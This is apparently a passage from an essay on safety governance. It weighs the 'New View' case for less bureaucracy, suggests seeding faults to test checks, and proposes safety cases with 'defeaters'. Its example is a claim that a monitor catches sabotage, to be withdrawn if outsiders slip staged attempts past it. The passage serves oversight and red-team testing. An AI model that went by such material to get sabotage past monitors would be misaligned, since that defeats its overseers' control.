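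Many safety researchers who favor less bureaucracy belong to a school known as the "New View". *The Emperor has no clothes* (2020), a review of the school's work, argues that no published, peer-reviewed evidence shows that its ideas work in practice. Even so, BP's overloaded refineries are a reason to take reducing bureaucracy seriously. Before deleting a check, though, a developer should plant some faults to see whether the check catches them, since a check that finds few problems may be useless or may be preventing them.

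Haddon-Cave prefers documents written by the people who do the work, but those people may be the most habituated. A developer could have its engineers write the safety case and ask outsiders to attack it. Khlaaf and Myers West point to an established technique that would help, which is to include *defeaters*, or statements of what would undermine a claim. For example, engineers who claim that a monitor catches sabotage could agree beforehand to withdraw the claim if outsiders get more than one of ten staged attempts past it.
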